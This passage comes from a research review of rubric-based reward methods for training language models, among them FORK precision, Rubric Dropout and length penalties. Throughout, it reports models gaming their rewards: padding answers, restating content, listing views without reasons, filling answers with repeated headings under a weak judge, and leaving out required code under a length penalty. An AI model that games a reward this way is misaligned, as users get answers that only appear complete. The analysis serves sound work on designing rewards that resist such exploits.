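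Plain coverage would prefer the long answer, by 1.0 to 0.8. FORK would do so only if β were above about 2.4.

### Where the credit goes

The padded answer shows how much depends on the threshold. Its eight sentences would receive these credits if the judge wrongly accepted the last one as a call for easier voting:

| Sentence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Opening about democracy | 0 |
| Duty to fellow citizens | 0.5 |
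| Duty restated | 0.5 |
| Poorer and younger people | 1 |
| Freedom to refuse | 0.5 |
| Freedom restated | 0.5 |
| Careless votes | 1 |
| Running of elections and turnout | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, seven of the eight sentences count as needed and the answer scores 0.93, more than the good answer's 0.89. Deleting the two restatements would lower the score from 0.93 to 0.91. With a threshold of 0.6, only three count as needed and the score falls to 0.55. At that threshold, neither a restated sentence nor its restatement counts as needed, but the model can fix this by deleting the restatement.

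The worst sentence, about turnout, gets full credit under both thresholds. FORK requires the judge to accept the earlier verdict on each criterion, even where it would have judged differently. A false match therefore raises precision as well as recall.

The penalty may also miss stock openings and closings. If the splitter treats them as transitions, it discards them, and discarded text doesn't count toward the total number of units.

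The researchers tested the method's judgments of which units were needed by deleting units from 40 answers (723 units in total), starting with those marked as unneeded. Recall hardly fell until 40% of all units were gone. Since the method had marked 51% as unneeded, it probably marked some content needed to meet the criteria. Asking the judge directly which units were unneeded worked less well, because recall fell gradually from the start.

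### What FORK changed

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate, medical test set | Characters | Win rate, HealthBench |
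|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 | – |
| Plain coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 | 71.6% |
| Precision by direct questions | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 | 63.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training by comparing the current model's answers with the original model's. In the detailed results of *Eat Your Precision*, OnlineRubrics has win rates of 10.6% and 22.1%, and the original coverage reward has lower ones. The abstract gives 10.6% and 22.1% as the win rates of the original coverage reward, so it understates FORK's advantage over that reward.

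FORK with β at 1 kept about three quarters of the recall gain from plain coverage training. With β at 1.25, recall was 35.8, as high as with plain coverage training, and answers were still 2.1 times shorter. Training can therefore make answers much shorter without lowering measured coverage.

However, plain coverage was an unusually weak baseline. In one example, the model finished its answer, signed off as "Qwen" and started again, several times. Answers averaged 9,195 characters, so many probably hit the training limit of 2,000 tokens. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the stronger judge, answers grew only to 5,778 characters.

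The "overall preference" run used a simpler reward, in which a judge compared each new answer with one from the original model and was told to consider coverage, necessity and correctness. Its win rates were almost the same as FORK's, but its recall was five points lower, so FORK's elaborate accounting helped mainly to preserve coverage.

FORK's answers were still 45% longer than the original model's. GPT-5.4 rated them less concise (4.49 vs. 5.58 out of 7) but more complete (5.73 vs. 4.83) and slightly better overall. Answers from the plain coverage run scored only 1.14 for conciseness.

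FORK had a smaller effect in science, where it raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5% and shortened answers by about a third. On ResearchQA, a separate set of science questions, the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but recall fell from 64.4 to 58.9.

All these verdicts come from a language model whose instructions mention conciseness and relevance. FORK also won at least 84% of medical comparisons under another set of instructions, so its success doesn't depend on one prompt. These results don't show whether patients or doctors would agree.

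### General rules against padding

A trainer can also include a rule against padding in every rubric. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) did this after early experiments in which models sometimes wrote overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. The rule requires a response to address the request "without excessive or off-topic information".

The FORK researchers tested a similar approach with two general criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be needed and the other requiring every claim to be correct. Answers were only 8% shorter than with plain coverage. The win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%, though on HealthBench it rose from 7.1% to 18.5%.

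One likely reason is that a yes-or-no criterion gives no credit for partial improvement. An answer that loses half its filler still fails, whereas FORK's precision rises with each unneeded sentence removed. The two criteria also share the reward with about 26 others. On a question with five reference views, one general criterion of equal weight would make up a sixth of the reward, so it might have more effect.

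This result doesn't show that the requirement failed in the original checklist training. That training used checklist scores to pair better answers with worse ones for DPO, while the FORK researchers used GRPO.

They also increased the weight of criteria about what answers should avoid, which Mahmoud and colleagues had not tried. The change hardly helped. Answers averaged 9,106 characters and won 8.5% of comparisons on the medical test set. The avoidance criteria in these rubrics may not have addressed padding, in which case weighting them more heavily couldn't reduce it.

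### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random part of it at every training step, typically 30% or 50% of the criteria. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from earning a reward every time.

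In one study, Qwen3 models were trained with a weak judge and also scored by a stronger one. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores rose at first and then fell, while the weak judge's kept rising. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

For the largest model, 50% dropout raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. Peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit came from a smaller decline afterwards. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

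The medical gains are less certain. The largest was 3.0 points, for the four-billion-parameter model, which scored 23.2 without dropout and 26.2 with 50% dropout. A second run with 50% dropout scored only 23.1. Most other settings had only one run.

A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. If two criteria cover the same thing, independent 50% dropout removes both about a quarter of the time, while Block Dropout removes both half the time. This could help when a list of perspectives contains one view under two labels.

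Dropout would probably be less effective against padding on contested questions. It always keeps at least three criteria, so it could remove at most two of the five voting references. An answer that names all five camps would satisfy whichever references remained, and filler would still not lower its score. Yang and colleagues found more varied text in the dropout runs, but they don't report whether answers became shorter.

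### Side effects of length penalties

A length penalty can change how a model works as well as how much it writes. In a small study of mathematics training, researchers rewarded small models for correct solutions and reduced the reward for long ones:

Reward = correctness × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here z is a solution's length compared with the other correct solutions in its group, σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong solution gets no reward, however short it is. The researchers eventually cut one model's output to about 15% of its original length. With α at 0.4, its accuracy on competition problems held steady.

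The models took more shortcuts in other tasks, though. When the researchers asked the models to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, the original model was right 94% of the time and the penalised one 84%. In half of its wrong answers, the penalised model had checked whole paragraphs instead of single words. In some coding tasks, a more heavily penalised model left out code that needed no changes, although the instructions asked for all of it. When the later code did need changes, the model included it.

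On requests involving fraud or deception, penalised models gave blunt refusals more often and explained refusals less often. They also acknowledged relying on a hint more often, which is a welcome change, and the quality of their answers to 100 ordinary chat prompts did not clearly change.

These findings apply to contested questions only by analogy, since the penalty mostly shortened reasoning about mathematics. They are a reason to check whether a penalised model starts to leave out views that seem dispensable. If coverage replaced correctness in the formula, a refusal would earn nothing, but an answer could still leave out a view and earn as much as a complete one. For example, with α at 0.4, an answer one standard deviation shorter than average with coverage of 0.8 would earn about 0.71, and so would an answer one standard deviation longer than average with full coverage.

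### Which exploits does each remedy reach?

The table gives predictions for contested questions, assuming a lenient matcher:

| Remedy | Padding | Over-listing | Templates | Bare names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per word | Discourages it | Discourages long lists | Encourages them | Encourages them |
| Allowance, then charge | Discourages it beyond the allowance | Discourages long lists | No effect | No effect |
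| FORK | Discourages most of it | Discourages unmatched entries | Little effect | Little effect |
| General rule against padding | Small effect | Small effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Rubric Dropout | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

The uniqueness reward that Fu and colleagues used would discourage repeated entries but not irrelevant ones.

None of these remedies addresses answers that name views without giving reasons for them. Under FORK, the sentence that lists five camps is a single unit. If the judge accepts it as covering all five views, precision and recall are both 1, the maximum. Only a matcher that requires reasons would prevent this.

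### Judging correctness when people disagree

FORK's correctness check suits factual claims, such as the dose of a medicine, better than claims like "Voting is a duty", which aren't true or false in the same way. A judge could reject every such sentence, which would leave precision at zero, or accept them all, which would make the check useless. A judge that accepted only the views it was biased towards would be worst, because training would then favour one side.

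A trainer could ask instead whether the answer describes the view correctly. "Supporters say that voting is a duty" is a factual claim about supporters, and a judge can check it. Some views also depend on facts, such as whether fines increase turnout among poorer voters. A fair account may have to report a mistaken belief because the view's supporters give it as their reason, so the judge would have to distinguish reporting that belief from endorsing it.

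A harder problem is that FORK gives credit only for content that helps to meet a criterion. Suppose the good answer includes the fifth view, so that its four sentences cover the whole list and score 1.0. Someone then adds a sentence about people whose religion forbids them to take part in politics, which is a real objection to compulsory voting but isn't on the list. Precision falls to 4/5 and the score to 0.89, the same score the answer would get if it had instead left out one of the five listed views.

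Plain coverage would ignore the extra view, while FORK penalises it. This penalty conflicts with Sorensen and colleagues' aim of presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. FORK's results on ResearchQA suggest that the penalty can remove useful content. The FORK model had not trained on that benchmark's rubrics, and it met fewer of their criteria than the plain coverage model did. On HealthBench, which was also new to it, recall fell by only 0.7 points.

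TREC's optional facts offer a partial solution. A trainer could keep a second list of views that are acceptable but not required, and leave sentences about them out of the precision calculation. TREC assessors also read all the systems' responses before completing their lists, so a good response could add a fact they had not thought of. A trainer could collect unlisted views from the model's own answers and check whether people hold them. An answer would still lose points for including a view missing from both lists.

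### Do minority views disappear first?

No experiment described here measures whether penalties affect minority views most. The FORK and Rubric Dropout studies used medical and science criteria, which don't represent groups of people. There are still reasons to expect this effect.

When a model isn't sure whether a view is on the reference list, a penalty makes guessing riskier. The table shows how likely a match must be before it pays to add one 18-word sentence to the good voting answer, which already covers four of five views (own calculation):

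| Reward | Chance of a match needed |
|---|---|
| Plain coverage | Anything above 0% |
| TREC allowance, β = 1 | 7% |
| Charge of 0.1 per 100 words | 9% |
| FORK, β = 1.25 | 40% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 51% |

A model can predict with fair confidence that a list of views on compulsory voting includes civic duty. It can predict the religious objection with less confidence, even when the list contains it. Under FORK, leaving out such a view can therefore give a higher expected score. The same incentive would also remove invented positions, so a shorter list of views isn't necessarily worse.

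Weighting views by popularity would increase the risk. In the gun control example from OvertonBench, the view that about 5% of participants held would add only 0.05 to coverage, compared with 0.17 under equal weights. A penalty of 0.3 per 100 words would subtract 0.054 for an 18-word explanation of that view, so leaving it out would raise the reward even if it were certain to be on the list.
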